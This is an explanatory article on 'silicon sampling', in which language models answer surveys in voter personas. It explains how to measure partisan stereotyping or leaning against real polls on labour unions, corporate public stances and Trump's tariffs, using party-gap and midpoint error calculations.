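# Political and demographic bias in chatbots' answers on unions, corporate statements and tariffs

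## Asking a chatbot to answer as a voter

In silicon sampling, researchers ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer survey questions in the role of many different people. They describe each person to the model, often by party, sex, race, age and income, and record its answer. To look for political and demographic bias in the model, they can compare these simulated answers, called a silicon sample, with a poll of real people who fit the same descriptions. The test cases here are three contested American questions: whether people approve of labour unions, whether companies should take public stances, and whether tariffs are good policy.

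Suppose a researcher instructs a model to answer as a Republican, asks whether it approves of labour unions, and repeats this for a thousand differently described Republicans, and 40% of the answers are "approve" (an invented number). The obvious poll to compare this with is Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence*, from August 2026, in which 52% of Republicans approved. The full table shows that 43% disapproved and 6% had no opinion (Gallup, 2026). Approval would then be 12 points lower among the simulated Republicans than among the real ones, and this gap could have several quite different causes.

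### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A political role works the same way. If the text already contains "I am a strong Republican", this changes the probabilities of "approve" and "disapprove" later in the text.

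Those probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and used more than 45 terabytes of text. Later, in preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions in a certain tone and declines some requests. A political tilt could enter at either stage.

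The later training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this problem in *instruction-tuned* models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. When researchers asked for one random outcome at a time, the model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, even though it correctly gave a 70–30 split when asked to describe the distribution. This matters for silicon samples because the standard procedure treats each call as one draw from a group's range of opinion. A model could have the right figures for Republicans' views on unions and still return a thousand identical answers.

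### Persona prompts and party labels

A persona prompt instructs a chatbot to answer as a person with stated traits. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) prints one in full. Morris and the polling company Verasight wrote a few lines about each of the 1,500 respondents to a real survey from June 2025, covering age, gender, race, education, income, home state, ideology and the party the person votes with. The prompt includes this description, the question and the permitted answers, and instructs the model to "act as a substitute for a human respondent" and give the answer that is "most likely given the question and persona".

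Requesting the most likely answer is a problem. If 52% of one type of Republican approve of unions, "approve" is the most likely answer for each of them, so a perfectly informed model that followed the instruction exactly would report 100% approval. If the true figure were 48%, it would report zero. Variation between personas reduces the effect, but the prompt still requests only each type's most common view, while a poll would also count the minority.

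Before blaming the model for a gap between its answers and a poll's, a researcher also has to check that the party labels in the prompt and the poll describe the same people. American pollsters usually measure party identification, meaning the party people consider themselves part of, whatever their voter registration. A typical question asks whether people think of themselves as "a Democrat, a Republican, or an Independent", and *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) uses that wording in its personas. Many polls then ask the independents which party they feel closer to. Those who name one are "leaners", and pollsters differ on whether to count them with the party or with the independents. Gallup's union table gives independents their own column (70% approve), which apparently includes the leaners. A persona prompt that says someone "votes more with"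 the Republicans therefore arguably describes a wider group than Gallup's Republican column.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

The idea and the name come from Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University, who published their paper in *Political Analysis* in 2023. Their work is now dated because it used a version of GPT-3 that had only been pretrained. They wrote first-person backstories ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican") from the records of real survey respondents and let the model continue the text.

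Their method addresses an obvious objection, which is that the people who write text on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. To estimate a vote share, they combined two quantities:

share voting Republican = sum, over all types of person, of (share of that type in the population) × (probability that the model votes Republican in that role)

The population shares came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, so the model had to supply only the second factor. The result then depends on whether that factor is accurate for each type of person. They called this accuracy *algorithmic fidelity*. They argued that a language model contains many biases, each resembling those of some human group, and that a backstory selects among them.

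The results were good for the time. GPT-3's simulated voters gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in 2016, against 47.7% among the survey's respondents. For 2020, which came after its training text ended, they gave him 47.2%, against 41.2% among respondents. The errors slightly disfavored the Republican in 2012 and 2016 and the Democrat in 2020, so they did not consistently favor one party. Simulated and real votes agreed for 97% of strong partisans in all three elections. Among independents who leaned to neither party, agreement in 2020 was 53%, close to chance. But vote choice is one of the easiest answers to simulate, because party nearly determines it. Party is much less helpful for predicting views on unions, on which Republicans split almost evenly.

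Pollsters are interested in the method because few people respond to surveys. Morris and colleagues estimate that roughly 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, cite falls of about 15 to 30 percentage points over a decade in response rates to federal economic surveys. Gallup has begun its own tests with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. The project built simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, according to Marlar and Ritter in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. Gallup thinks simulated answers could be useful for testing questionnaires and exploring ideas before paying for fieldwork, but it has ruled out using them for its published population estimates.

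Companies also use silicon samples for market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a system that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive and tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The system's rankings of the products by intention to buy matched people's rankings about 90% as well as people's own rankings match when they repeat them. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies, which had mixed results. Some of the studies found that models distort the groups they simulate.

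A chatbot can match a group's percentages while mispredicting individual answers, because the errors can cancel out in the total. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models Taiwanese respondents' answers to up to 28 questions and had them predict the respondents' answers to other questions. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer.

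### Stereotyping or a default leaning

Two explanations for the gap between personas' answers and voters' answers get most of the attention. One is *stereotyping*, in which the model treats party as a stronger guide to opinion than it is among real people, so its Republicans are too hostile to unions and its Democrats too fond of them. The other is a *default leaning*, a consistent tilt in the model's answers without a persona that carries over into every role. A liberal leaning would make both its Republicans and its Democrats too fond of unions.

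Stereotyping and a liberal leaning would affect a chatbot's answers differently. In an invented example, stereotyping moves each party's union approval 8 points away from the other's, while a liberal leaning raises approval by 7 points in both parties.

| | Democrats approving of unions | Republicans approving of unions |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters, Gallup, August 2026 | 89% | 52% |
| Model with stereotyping only | 97% | 44% |
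| Model with a liberal leaning only | 96% | 59% |
| Model with both | 100% | 51% |

In the last row, the Republican persona looks almost perfect because the two errors nearly cancel. The Democratic figure would come to 104%, so it is capped at 100%. An accurate Republican persona is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased. If the Democratic persona is inaccurate, that result alone doesn't show which error caused it. Researchers need both parties' answers, preferably on several questions where a liberal leaning would push approval in different directions. For instance, it would raise approval of unions and probably lower approval of Trump's tariffs.

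There is some evidence for each explanation. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested a range of models on 30 policy questions and found that their answers relied heavily on the persona's party and much less on its other traits. Evidence for a default leaning comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated chatbot answers on 20 issues, including labour unions. On average, default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side, while approval of Grok's was nearly equal. Those answers were given without a persona, though, and a model might drop its leaning when given one.

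A chatbot answering as a voter may understate the differences between parties rather than stereotype them. In the 2026 Verasight experiments, Morris and colleagues found that simulated Republicans did not lean far enough right, simulated Democrats did not lean far enough left, and both groups' answers were too close to an even split. The design may explain part of this. Separate statistical models assigned each simulated person a party, an ideology and a past vote, so some of the "Republicans" may have been given views that few real Republicans hold.

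### Old data, wording and chance

A gap can also appear when neither explanation is true, possibly because the training data is out of date. Shor and colleagues say training data usually lags a model's release by at least a couple of years, and Republican opinion on unions has changed a lot over similar periods. Axios' *Republican support for unions plunged this year* (2025) reports Gallup figures of 56% approval in 2022 and 41% in 2025. Approval then rose to 52% in 2026. The 40% from the imaginary model at the start of this section would have been almost exactly right a year earlier, but it would look like a crude stereotype of Republicans to someone who had only the 2026 poll.

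Questions about new controversies are even harder for chatbots. Morris asked about a plan to limit local zoning rules, which people began debating after the model's training data ended. In the silicon sample, 59% favoured the plan, compared with 28% of real respondents. Another 29% of real respondents said they didn't know, an answer the model never gave.

Question wording can also produce a gap. Most Republicans approve of unions, but when Gallup asked in the same August 2026 poll whether unions should have more or less influence, 49% of Republicans wanted less and 19% wanted more. A model that treated the two questions as the same could match Republicans' answers on influence but not on approval.

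The wording of the persona prompt also affects the answers, even when the changes should be irrelevant. When Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about the same 200 respondents in 100 different orders, simulated support for tariffs on metals ranged from 27% to 35%. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests four other choices researchers make: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scales are presented. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only one can get a misleadingly good or bad result.

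Real polls also have sampling noise. A poll of 1,000 adults might include 300 Republicans, and in a group that size, chance alone can easily move a figure of 52% by 5 or 6 points in either direction. Morris and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their real survey data and measuring how far each differed from the full results. On approval of Donald Trump, the silicon sample's error of 2.1 points was close to what a fresh poll would show. On most other questions, its error was well above that of a fresh poll. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

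### What "bias" is measured against

"Bias" in this field is best read as distance from a named benchmark. Calling a Republican persona biased by 12 points on unions means that its answers fall 12 points short of a particular poll's figure for Republicans in a particular month. It doesn't imply that those Republicans are right or wrong.

Matching public opinion is the goal when a chatbot takes on a voter persona, but it is a strange standard for default answers. According to Gallup, 71% of Americans approve of unions, yet a chatbot that told everyone unions are a good thing would still be taking a side. More generally, Stray and colleagues say nobody has argued that either the distribution of public opinion or the zero point of a political quiz is neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) goes further, arguing that what looks neutral from one outlook may look biased from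 another.

Stray and colleagues propose a different test, in which a neutral answer gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue, and equal approval from each. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. GPT's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.72. These ratings measure how much people approve of answers addressed to them, so a chatbot could do well on this test and still describe Republicans' views on unions poorly.

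## What Democrats and Republicans say about unions, corporate statements and tariffs

American Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about tariffs than about unions or corporate statements. In Pew Research Center's *A Year Into Trump's Second Term, Americans' Views of the Economy Remain Negative* (2026), 71% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats approved of the Trump administration's tariff increases. The *party gap*, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a certain answer, was therefore 64 points. The gap on approval of unions was 37 points in Gallup's August 2026 poll. The gap on whether businesses should take public stances was 38 points in May 2025, based on figures from a yearly Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in Axios' *Americans now support corporate activism again*.

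These gaps depend on the exact question, so the table includes second questions on unions and tariffs. YouGov (2026) asked one of these in February, just after the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of labour unions | Gallup, August 2026 | 89% | 52% | 37 points |
| Want unions to have more influence | Gallup, August 2026 | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
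| Businesses should take public stances | Bentley-Gallup, May 2025 | 71% | 33% | 38 points |
| Approve of the tariff increases | Pew Research Center, January 2026 | 7% | 71% | 64 points |
| Tariffs will mostly benefit the country | Pew Research Center, January 2026 | 3% | 49% | 46 points |
| Trump should re-impose tariffs under another law | YouGov, February 2026 | 3% | 53% | 50 points |

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party, while Gallup and YouGov report independents separately. Leaners are usually less likely to share the party's views, so the partisan gap on tariffs would probably be wider under Gallup's narrower definition.

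### Unions

Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between 3 and 24 August 2026 and asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of labor unions?" Overall, 71% approved (70% among independents), 21% disapproved and 8% had no opinion. When Gallup first asked the question in 1936, 72% approved. Approval peaked at 75% in the 1950s and fell to a low of 48% in 2009.

In 2025, 41% of Republicans approved of labor unions, matching the party's average since 2001, according to Gallup's *Labor Union Approval Relatively Steady at 68% in U.S.* The years 2022 and 2026, when a majority of Republicans approved, were exceptions. Republican approval rose to 52% in 2026 while Democratic approval barely changed (90% to 89%), so the gap between the parties shrank from 49 points to 37.

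Part of the latest 11-point rise among Republicans could be chance, because only 298 of the 1,200 people polled were Republicans. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for the full sample, including an allowance for weighting, which implies roughly 4 × √(1,200 ÷ 298), or 8 points, for Republicans. If the 2025 poll had about as many Republicans, the margin on the difference between the two years is 8 × √2, or about 11 points. Republicans very likely became friendlier to unions, but the true change could be much smaller or larger than the poll shows.

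Other traits matter much less than party:

| Group | Approve of unions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 68% / 74% |
| White / non-white | 69% / 76% |
| Aged 18–34 / 35–54 / 55 and over | 77% / 74% / 67% |
| High school or less / some college / college graduate | 66% / 74% / 75% |
| Household income under $50,000 / $50,000–100,000 / over $100,000 | 68% / 75% / 73% |

The widest of these differences is the 10 points between the youngest and oldest groups. Approval is lowest among people with the least schooling and the lowest incomes, contrary to the idea that unions are a cause for poorer workers. But these groups aren't more hostile to unions. Disapproval was 22% among people with a high school education or less and 21% among college graduates. The two groups differed mostly in the share with no opinion, 12% against 4%. A silicon sample that never answers "don't know" can't reproduce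 this pattern. Poorer people also have less contact with unions, with 4% of those in households earning under $50,000 belonging to one, compared with 12% in both higher income groups.

Gallup also asked whether people would like labor unions in the United States to have more, the same or less influence than today, and the parties differed more sharply on this than on approval. Only 6% of Democrats wanted less, compared with about half of Republicans. Another 19% of Republicans wanted more influence and 28% wanted the same amount, so 47% wanted unions to keep at least their present influence. That is not far from the share who approve of unions, so Republicans' answers to the two questions conflict less than they appear to. Many Republicans seem content with unions as they are and don't want them to grow.

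Approval of unions doesn't imply much trust in them either. In June 2026, only 26% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in organised labour, and another 47% had "some" (Gallup, 2026).

Republican politicians are another poor guide to what Republican voters think of unions. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* describes Trump's orders removing collective bargaining rights from much of the federal workforce, and House Republicans' investigations of the United Auto Workers, the United Steelworkers and other unions. News coverage of the party is full of such conflicts, and a model that learned what "Republicans" think from it might easily underestimate Republican voters' approval of unions.

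### Corporate statements

Companies and their leaders take positions on many subjects, and not all of those positions are liberal. Wahba (2026), in *Americans are growing tired of CEOs lecturing them on social issues*, mentions Elon Musk of Tesla attacking diversity programmes, a former head of Levi's campaigning against gun violence, and the founder of Starbucks encouraging customers to talk to baristas about race. Companies have also issued statements on the pandemic, the killing of George Floyd and abortion law. They can face criticism for staying silent, too. Some Disney employees protested because the company hadn't condemned a Florida schools bill sooner (Spectrum News 13, 2024).

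The Bentley-Gallup survey, which began in 2022, is a web survey of several thousand members of Gallup's panel. One question is whether businesses, "in general, should take a public stance on current events". The yes and no answers add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't answer "don't know", although they could when asked about unions.

In June 2022, 48% answered yes. Gallup's *U.S. Adults Split on Companies Taking Political, Social Stances* (2022) reports that 75% of Democrats, 40% of independents and 18% of Republicans did. National support then fell to 41% in 2023 and 38% in 2024, mainly because support dropped among Democrats. *Fewer Americans Back Businesses Wading Into Current Events* (Marken and Nicola, 2023) reports 62% support among Democrats and 17% among Republicans. In 2024 the figures were 53% and 22%, according to Gallup's *Americans Still Want Business to Stay Quiet on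 Public Policy* (2024). The party gap narrowed from 57 points to 31 in two years, and most Republicans opposed corporate statements throughout.

Support then jumped to 51% in May 2025, rising 18 points among Democrats to 71% and 11 points among Republicans to 33%. Gallup's *Support for Businesses Taking a Public Stance Rebounds* (2025) reports gains of at least 10 points in most major demographic groups.

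In May 2026, support was 47%, down 4 points. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) and Gallup's summary (2026) don't split this national figure by party, so 2025 remains the benchmark for Democratic and Republican personas. News coverage, including *Fewer Americans support companies taking stances on hot-button issues* (Chalfant, 2026), reported the fall. But with about 3,000 people in each year's sample, the margin of error on the change is also about 4 points, so opinion may have barely changed.

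Race matters more to views on corporate statements than to views on unions. In 2023, 61% of Black Americans, 48% of Hispanic Americans and 35% of White Americans wanted businesses to take stances. Marken and Nicola describe race as having its own effect, nearly as strong as that of party. Among Asian Americans, the figure was 74% in 2022 but fell 27 points by 2024. Age and sex made smaller differences. In 2022, 59% of adults under 30 and 43% of those aged 60 and over wanted businesses to take stances, as did 52% of women and 43% of men.

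Support also varies with the subject of the statement. In 2025, majorities wanted businesses to take stances on free speech and climate change (58% each), mental health (57%), diversity, equity and inclusion (56%) and health care (55%). Fewer wanted stances on immigration (41%) and international conflicts (33%). In 2024, the Bentley-Gallup survey also covered election candidates, and 17% wanted businesses to take a stance on them.

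The parties also differ on which subjects companies should speak about. In 2024, 79% of Democrats wanted companies to speak about diversity and 78% about climate change. Republicans were most open to statements on free speech (36%), mental health (33%) and health care (28%), compared with the 22% who supported corporate stances in general. The general question refers to "current events" without naming a subject, so a Republican who thinks of diversity programmes may answer differently from one who thinks of free speech.

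Other pollsters have got quite different results by changing the question:

- Brunswick Group (2026), a consultancy, offered voters the option that businesses should "stay neutral and focus on serving their customers". Nearly two-thirds chose it.
- In a Stanford survey of 2,800 Americans, about 55% thought the chief executives of large corporations should advocate for social and political issues, down from 65% in 2018. Wahba reports that people mainly wanted to hear about matters close to the company's own business.
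- Public Affairs Council (2026) had pollsters ask whether businesses should maintain their existing climate commitments despite changes in federal policy. Among Democrats 66% said they should, and so did 54% of Republicans, a gap of only 12 points.

National support for corporate activism in 2026 ranged from about a third to more than half, depending on how the question was worded. The answers on climate are perhaps the most surprising, because the parties are far apart on the subject, yet a majority of Republicans gave the answer one would expect from Democrats. This is possibly because keeping a promise sounds less political than taking a stance.

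People are also less keen on hearing from their own employer. In 2025, 60% of employed Americans said their employer should not share a stance on current events with its staff. If a persona prompt asks about "companies", the model could therefore err simply by answering as an employee when the poll's respondents answered as members of the public.

### Tariffs

In a Pew survey of 8,512 adults conducted from 20 to 26 January 2026, 37% approved of the administration substantially increasing tariffs and 60% disapproved. Opposition was more intense than support. 70% of Democrats strongly disapproved, while 13% of all adults strongly approved.

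Although 71% of Republicans approved of the tariff increases, only 49% expected mostly positive effects for the country when Pew asked about the coming years. Another 34% expected a mixture, and 17% expected mostly negative effects. Fewer still, 36%, expected mostly positive effects for themselves and their families. At least 22% of Republicans must therefore have approved without expecting the tariffs to be mostly good for the country. They may have seen tariffs as a bargaining tool, or simply supported the president.

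Few Democrats make this distinction. Among them, 7% approved of tariffs, 3% expected the country to benefit and 84% expected harm. A model that predicts approval of tariffs from beliefs about their economic effects could therefore be accurate for Democrats but underestimate Republican approval by more than 20 points.

Even fewer people want higher tariffs. In the YouGov poll of 20–23 February, 13% of Americans wanted tariffs increased, 24% wanted them kept the same and 47% wanted them decreased. Among Republicans who support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 35% wanted increases, compared with at most 10% of other Republicans. MAGA supporters made up 59% of Republicans, so probably a little over a fifth of all Republicans wanted increases. The Supreme Court had just removed many of the tariffs, so some people who answered "the same" may have meant the tariffs before the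 ruling and others those that survived it.

Republicans disagreed about the ruling itself. Among MAGA supporters, 18% approved of it and 64% disapproved, while among other Republicans 51% approved and 26% disapproved. The 33-point difference in approval is nearly as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on unions. A persona prompt with only the label "Republican" doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and if a model answers like a typical Trump supporter, its answers won't represent the 30% of Republicans who say they aren't MAGA supporters.

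Democrats and Republicans disagree partly about what a tariff is. *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs* (Manak, 2026) reports on a January survey of 2,203 adults by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, and Morning Consult. In the survey, 59% of Democrats called a tariff a tax on foreign products that Americans buy, while 51% of Republicans called it a fee that foreigners pay. Even after the pollsters explained that tariffs act as a tax on American consumers and businesses, only 26% of Republicans chose higher prices as the main impact of tariffs, while 41% chose the protection of manufacturing jobs. Among Democrats, 55% chose higher prices.

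Republicans had mixed views on tariffs against China, though. While 46% thought the level was about right, 30% thought it was too high and only 9% too low. Among Democrats, 67% thought it was too high.

The same survey tested how much the president's party matters. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read about a Democratic president, a Republican president or a president of unstated party, and asked whether the president should be able to raise tariffs on a range of products. People in both parties gave less leeway to a president from the other side, and the effect was stronger among Democrats. Manak concludes that Democrats have probably not become more favourable to trade and are mostly reacting to Trump. If so, "Are tariffs good policy?" and "Do you approve of Trump's tariffs?" are different questions, and a chatbot's answers to one are weak evidence about its accuracy on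 the other.

YouGov found that college graduates were more likely than others to want lower tariffs. This was true among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and at every income level.

### How quickly opinion moves

Opinion on these subjects changes at different speeds. Views of Trump's tariff increases have been fairly stable since April 2025, according to Pew. Republicans also gave similar answers to two differently worded questions asked eight months apart. In the May 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey, 49% of them thought increased tariffs did more good than harm (Gallup, 2025), and in Pew's later poll, 49% expected the tariffs to benefit the country.

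National support for corporate statements rose 13 points in one year. The margin of error on that change is between 3 and 4 points, so chance can't explain it. Republican approval of unions also changed by 11 points in a year, though that figure is less certain. Between 2023 and 2026, Republicans' answers about union influence stayed the same, while the share of Democrats who wanted unions to have more influence rose from 61% to 73%.

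Such changes matter for any model trained on older text. A model that still gave the 2025 figures for union approval would seem to stereotype Republicans. If it instead gave each party's average since 2001 (79% for Democrats and 41% for Republicans), the gap between the parties would be nearly right, but approval in both parties would be 10 or 11 points too low, which would look like a conservative leaning.

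The same thing could happen with corporate statements. A model that reproduced the 2024 figures in 2025 would have understated support by 18 points among Democrats and 11 points among Republicans. It would have seemed to lean against corporate activism and to understate the difference between the parties, even though its figures were correct for 2024.

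## Measuring the gap between a persona and the voters it stands for

To compare a chatbot's Republican personas with real Republicans, a researcher has to turn a poll question into a prompt, collect many personas' answers and reduce them to a percentage. Each step can move that percentage by several points, so some of the measured gap may come from the procedure rather than the model.

### From a poll question to a simulated percentage

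The researcher starts by copying a question word for word from an existing poll, because similar questions get different answers. In a YouGov (2026) poll, 53% of Republicans said Trump should re-impose tariffs, while in Pew Research Center's *Americans largely disapprove of Trump's tariff increases* (2026), 71% of Republicans approved of the increases. A model that matched YouGov's figure would look 18 points off when compared with Pew's.

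In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) wrote a persona for each real respondent in a survey. One begins "You are a 30-39 year-old White man living in the United States" and then gives education, party and ideology. Copying all the traits from one real person keeps the combinations realistic, so conservative Democrats appear about as often as they do among voters. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) listed the traits as bullet points and told the model to "predict how this specific person would answer". When they rewrote the list as a sentence, about 9% of the answers from two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran an identical prompt twice.

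The personas' party labels have to follow the poll's definition. A comparison with Pew Research Center's Republicans should include some personas who call themselves independents but lean Republican, while a comparison with Gallup's should leave them out.

The prompt must also list the permitted answers. Their order should vary between calls, as it does between interviews when Gallup asks about union influence. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers on an American survey, and 14% to 23% on an international one.

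If the list of answers has no "no opinion" option, the benchmark also has to leave out respondents with no opinion. In Gallup's poll, 52% of Republicans approved of unions and 43% disapproved, so approval among those with an opinion was 52 ÷ 95, or 55%. For Democrats it was 89 ÷ 94, or 95%. This makes the party gap 40 points instead of 37.

The simplest way to collect the answers is to make many separate calls to the model and count how often it gives each answer. The results have sampling error, as in a poll. If a model's true approval rate is 50%, a hundred calls will usually give a figure within 10 points of it, and a thousand calls a figure within 3.

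Researchers can read next-token probabilities from some models, which avoids this noise. If "approve" has a probability of 0.30, "disapprove" has 0.60 and other tokens share the rest, simulated approval is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33%. The method fails if the model would have started its answer with other words, such as "My answer is". It also requires access that many companies don't offer. Bang and colleagues read token probabilities from two open models but had to sample answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

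A third way is to have the model state a percentage for each option. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to political questions in the US and Germany. Stated percentages matched the answers of real groups best. The researchers advise against token probabilities, partly because those depended heavily on how the options were labelled and ordered. The larger models' answers agreed across layouts at 0.27 with the most common token-probability method and 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the permitted options, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the open models Bang and colleagues tested, over 99% of the probability fell on the permitted options, so stray tokens weren't a problem, but the models could still have favoured certain labels.

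Stated percentages are a limited way to study bias because they show what a model predicts about Republicans, which may differ from how it answers when playing one.

### Refusals and weights

Some answers will be unusable because the model refuses or never picks an option. Suppose 60 of 100 simulated Republicans approve of unions, 20 disapprove and 20 give no valid answer. Approval is 75% if the researcher drops the invalid answers, but could be anywhere from 60% to 80% depending on how those personas would have answered. A refusal is different from "no opinion", which is an answer real people give.

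Dropping refusals is risky because a model can refuse far more often for some groups than for others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes simulations of women answering a survey about abortion, in which a small Llama model refused for 61% of the personas without a high school education and 4% of those with some college. Models also differ in which prompts they fail to answer. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motive for their opinion, while Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt pushed it towards one side.

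Chen and colleagues report results both excluding invalid answers and counting them as wrong. The smallest model they tested often failed to produce valid percentages, and its accuracy on the American survey was 51% when invalid answers were excluded and 22% when they were counted as wrong.

Finally, the researcher weights the personas so that each simulated party has the same mix of people as the real one. Suppose 20% of simulated Republican graduates approve of unions, as do 30% of other simulated Republicans. If the simulation has equal numbers of each, the party's unweighted figure is 25%. If only a third of real Republicans are graduates, the weighted figure should be 27%. When personas are copied from a poll's respondents, the researcher can reuse the pollster's weights.

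### Party-gap error and midpoint error

With one percentage for each party, the researcher can calculate two errors:

party-gap error = |D(simulated) − R(simulated)| − |D(real) − R(real)|

midpoint error = [D(simulated) + R(simulated)] ÷ 2 − [D(real) + R(real)] ÷ 2

D and R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a certain answer, and the vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. A positive party-gap error means the model exaggerates the difference between the parties. The meaning of a midpoint error depends on the issue, since too much approval is a liberal error on unions but a conservative one on Trump's tariffs.

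In this example, the model's answers are invented and the real figures come from Gallup for unions and Pew Research Center for tariffs.

| Share approving | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions, real | 89% | 52% | 37 | 70.5 |
| Unions, invented personas | 98% | 25% | 73 | 61.5 |
| **Error on unions** | +9 | −27 | **+36** | **−9** |
| Tariffs, real | 7% | 71% | 64 | 39 |
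| Tariffs, invented personas | 1% | 95% | 94 | 48 |
| **Error on tariffs** | −6 | +24 | **+30** | **+9** |

The personas exaggerate both party gaps by at least 30 points. They also seem to lean conservative on both issues, approving too little of unions and too much of tariffs.

Noise in the poll can't explain the error in the party gap on unions. The margin of error in Gallup's poll is about 8 points for Republicans and 4 or 5 for Democrats, whose answers are more lopsided. Combining them gives a margin of about 9 points on the party gap and 5 on the midpoint. The party-gap error is four times its margin, while the midpoint error is only about twice its margin.

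Bang and colleagues estimated this kind of noise by comparing two separate groups of real respondents. The party gap in one group was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in the other, so even a perfect simulation wouldn't match a poll exactly.

Asking a model for the most likely answer turns any majority into 100%, which can produce errors as large as those in the table. If the prompt gave only the persona's party, even a perfectly informed model would have every persona approve of unions, making the party-gap error −37. On tariffs, it would have every Democrat disapprove and every Republican approve, making the error +36. The model would seem to erase party differences on unions and exaggerate them on tariffs.

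A midpoint error of zero doesn't prove much either. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes that a model's average position can be central because its answers are moderate or because strong answers on opposite sides cancel out. Similarly, if stereotyping moves the two parties the same distance in opposite directions, the midpoint is still exactly right.

### Why both midpoint errors look conservative

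The invented model's conservative tilt is mostly a *ceiling effect*. Real Democrats' approval of unions is already so high that the model can overstate it by at most 11 points. If the model makes the party gap 36 points too wide, at least 25 of those points must come from understating Republican approval, so the midpoint error can't be higher than (11 − 25) ÷ 2, or −7.

On tariffs, the model can understate Democrats' approval by at most 7 points, so at least 23 of the 30 extra points in the party gap must come from overstating Republicans' approval. The midpoint error therefore can't be lower than +8. Given how much the model exaggerates the party gaps, the actual errors of −9 and +9 are almost as far in the liberal direction as they could be.

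Log-odds avoid this limit because they have no maximum or minimum. The log-odds of a share *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. On this scale, the Democrats' move from 89% to 98% is larger than the Republicans' move from 52% to 25%.

| Log-odds of approving | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions, real | 2.09 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| Unions, invented personas | 3.89 | −1.10 | 1.40 |
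| **Error on unions** | +1.80 | −1.18 | **+0.31** |
| Tariffs, real | −2.59 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| Tariffs, invented personas | −4.60 | 2.94 | −0.83 |
| **Error on tariffs** | −2.01 | +2.05 | **+0.02** |

The same answers now look slightly liberal on unions and neutral on tariffs, so the verdict on the model's leaning depends on the scale.

Log-odds may be preferable for language models. A model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When a persona chooses between two one-token answers, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores. If a leaning added a fixed amount to the liberal answer's score, it would move every persona's log-odds equally, whatever the persona's party.

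But log-odds are very sensitive near the ends of the scale. If 96% of the Democratic personas approved of unions instead of 98%, the midpoint error would be −0.05 rather than +0.31. At 100%, the error would be infinite. With a hundred answers per party, changing two of them could change whether the model looks liberal or conservative.

A better solution is to choose questions on which neither party is already close to unanimous. In the most extreme stereotype possible, all Democrats would give the liberal answer and all Republicans the conservative one. The midpoint error would then be −20.5 percentage points on union approval, but only −2 on whether businesses should take public stances (71% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said they should in 2025). On whether unions should have more influence (73% and 19%), it would be +4, which looks slightly liberal. The question on corporate statements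 is therefore the best of the three main questions for detecting a leaning.

### Telling stereotyping from a leaning

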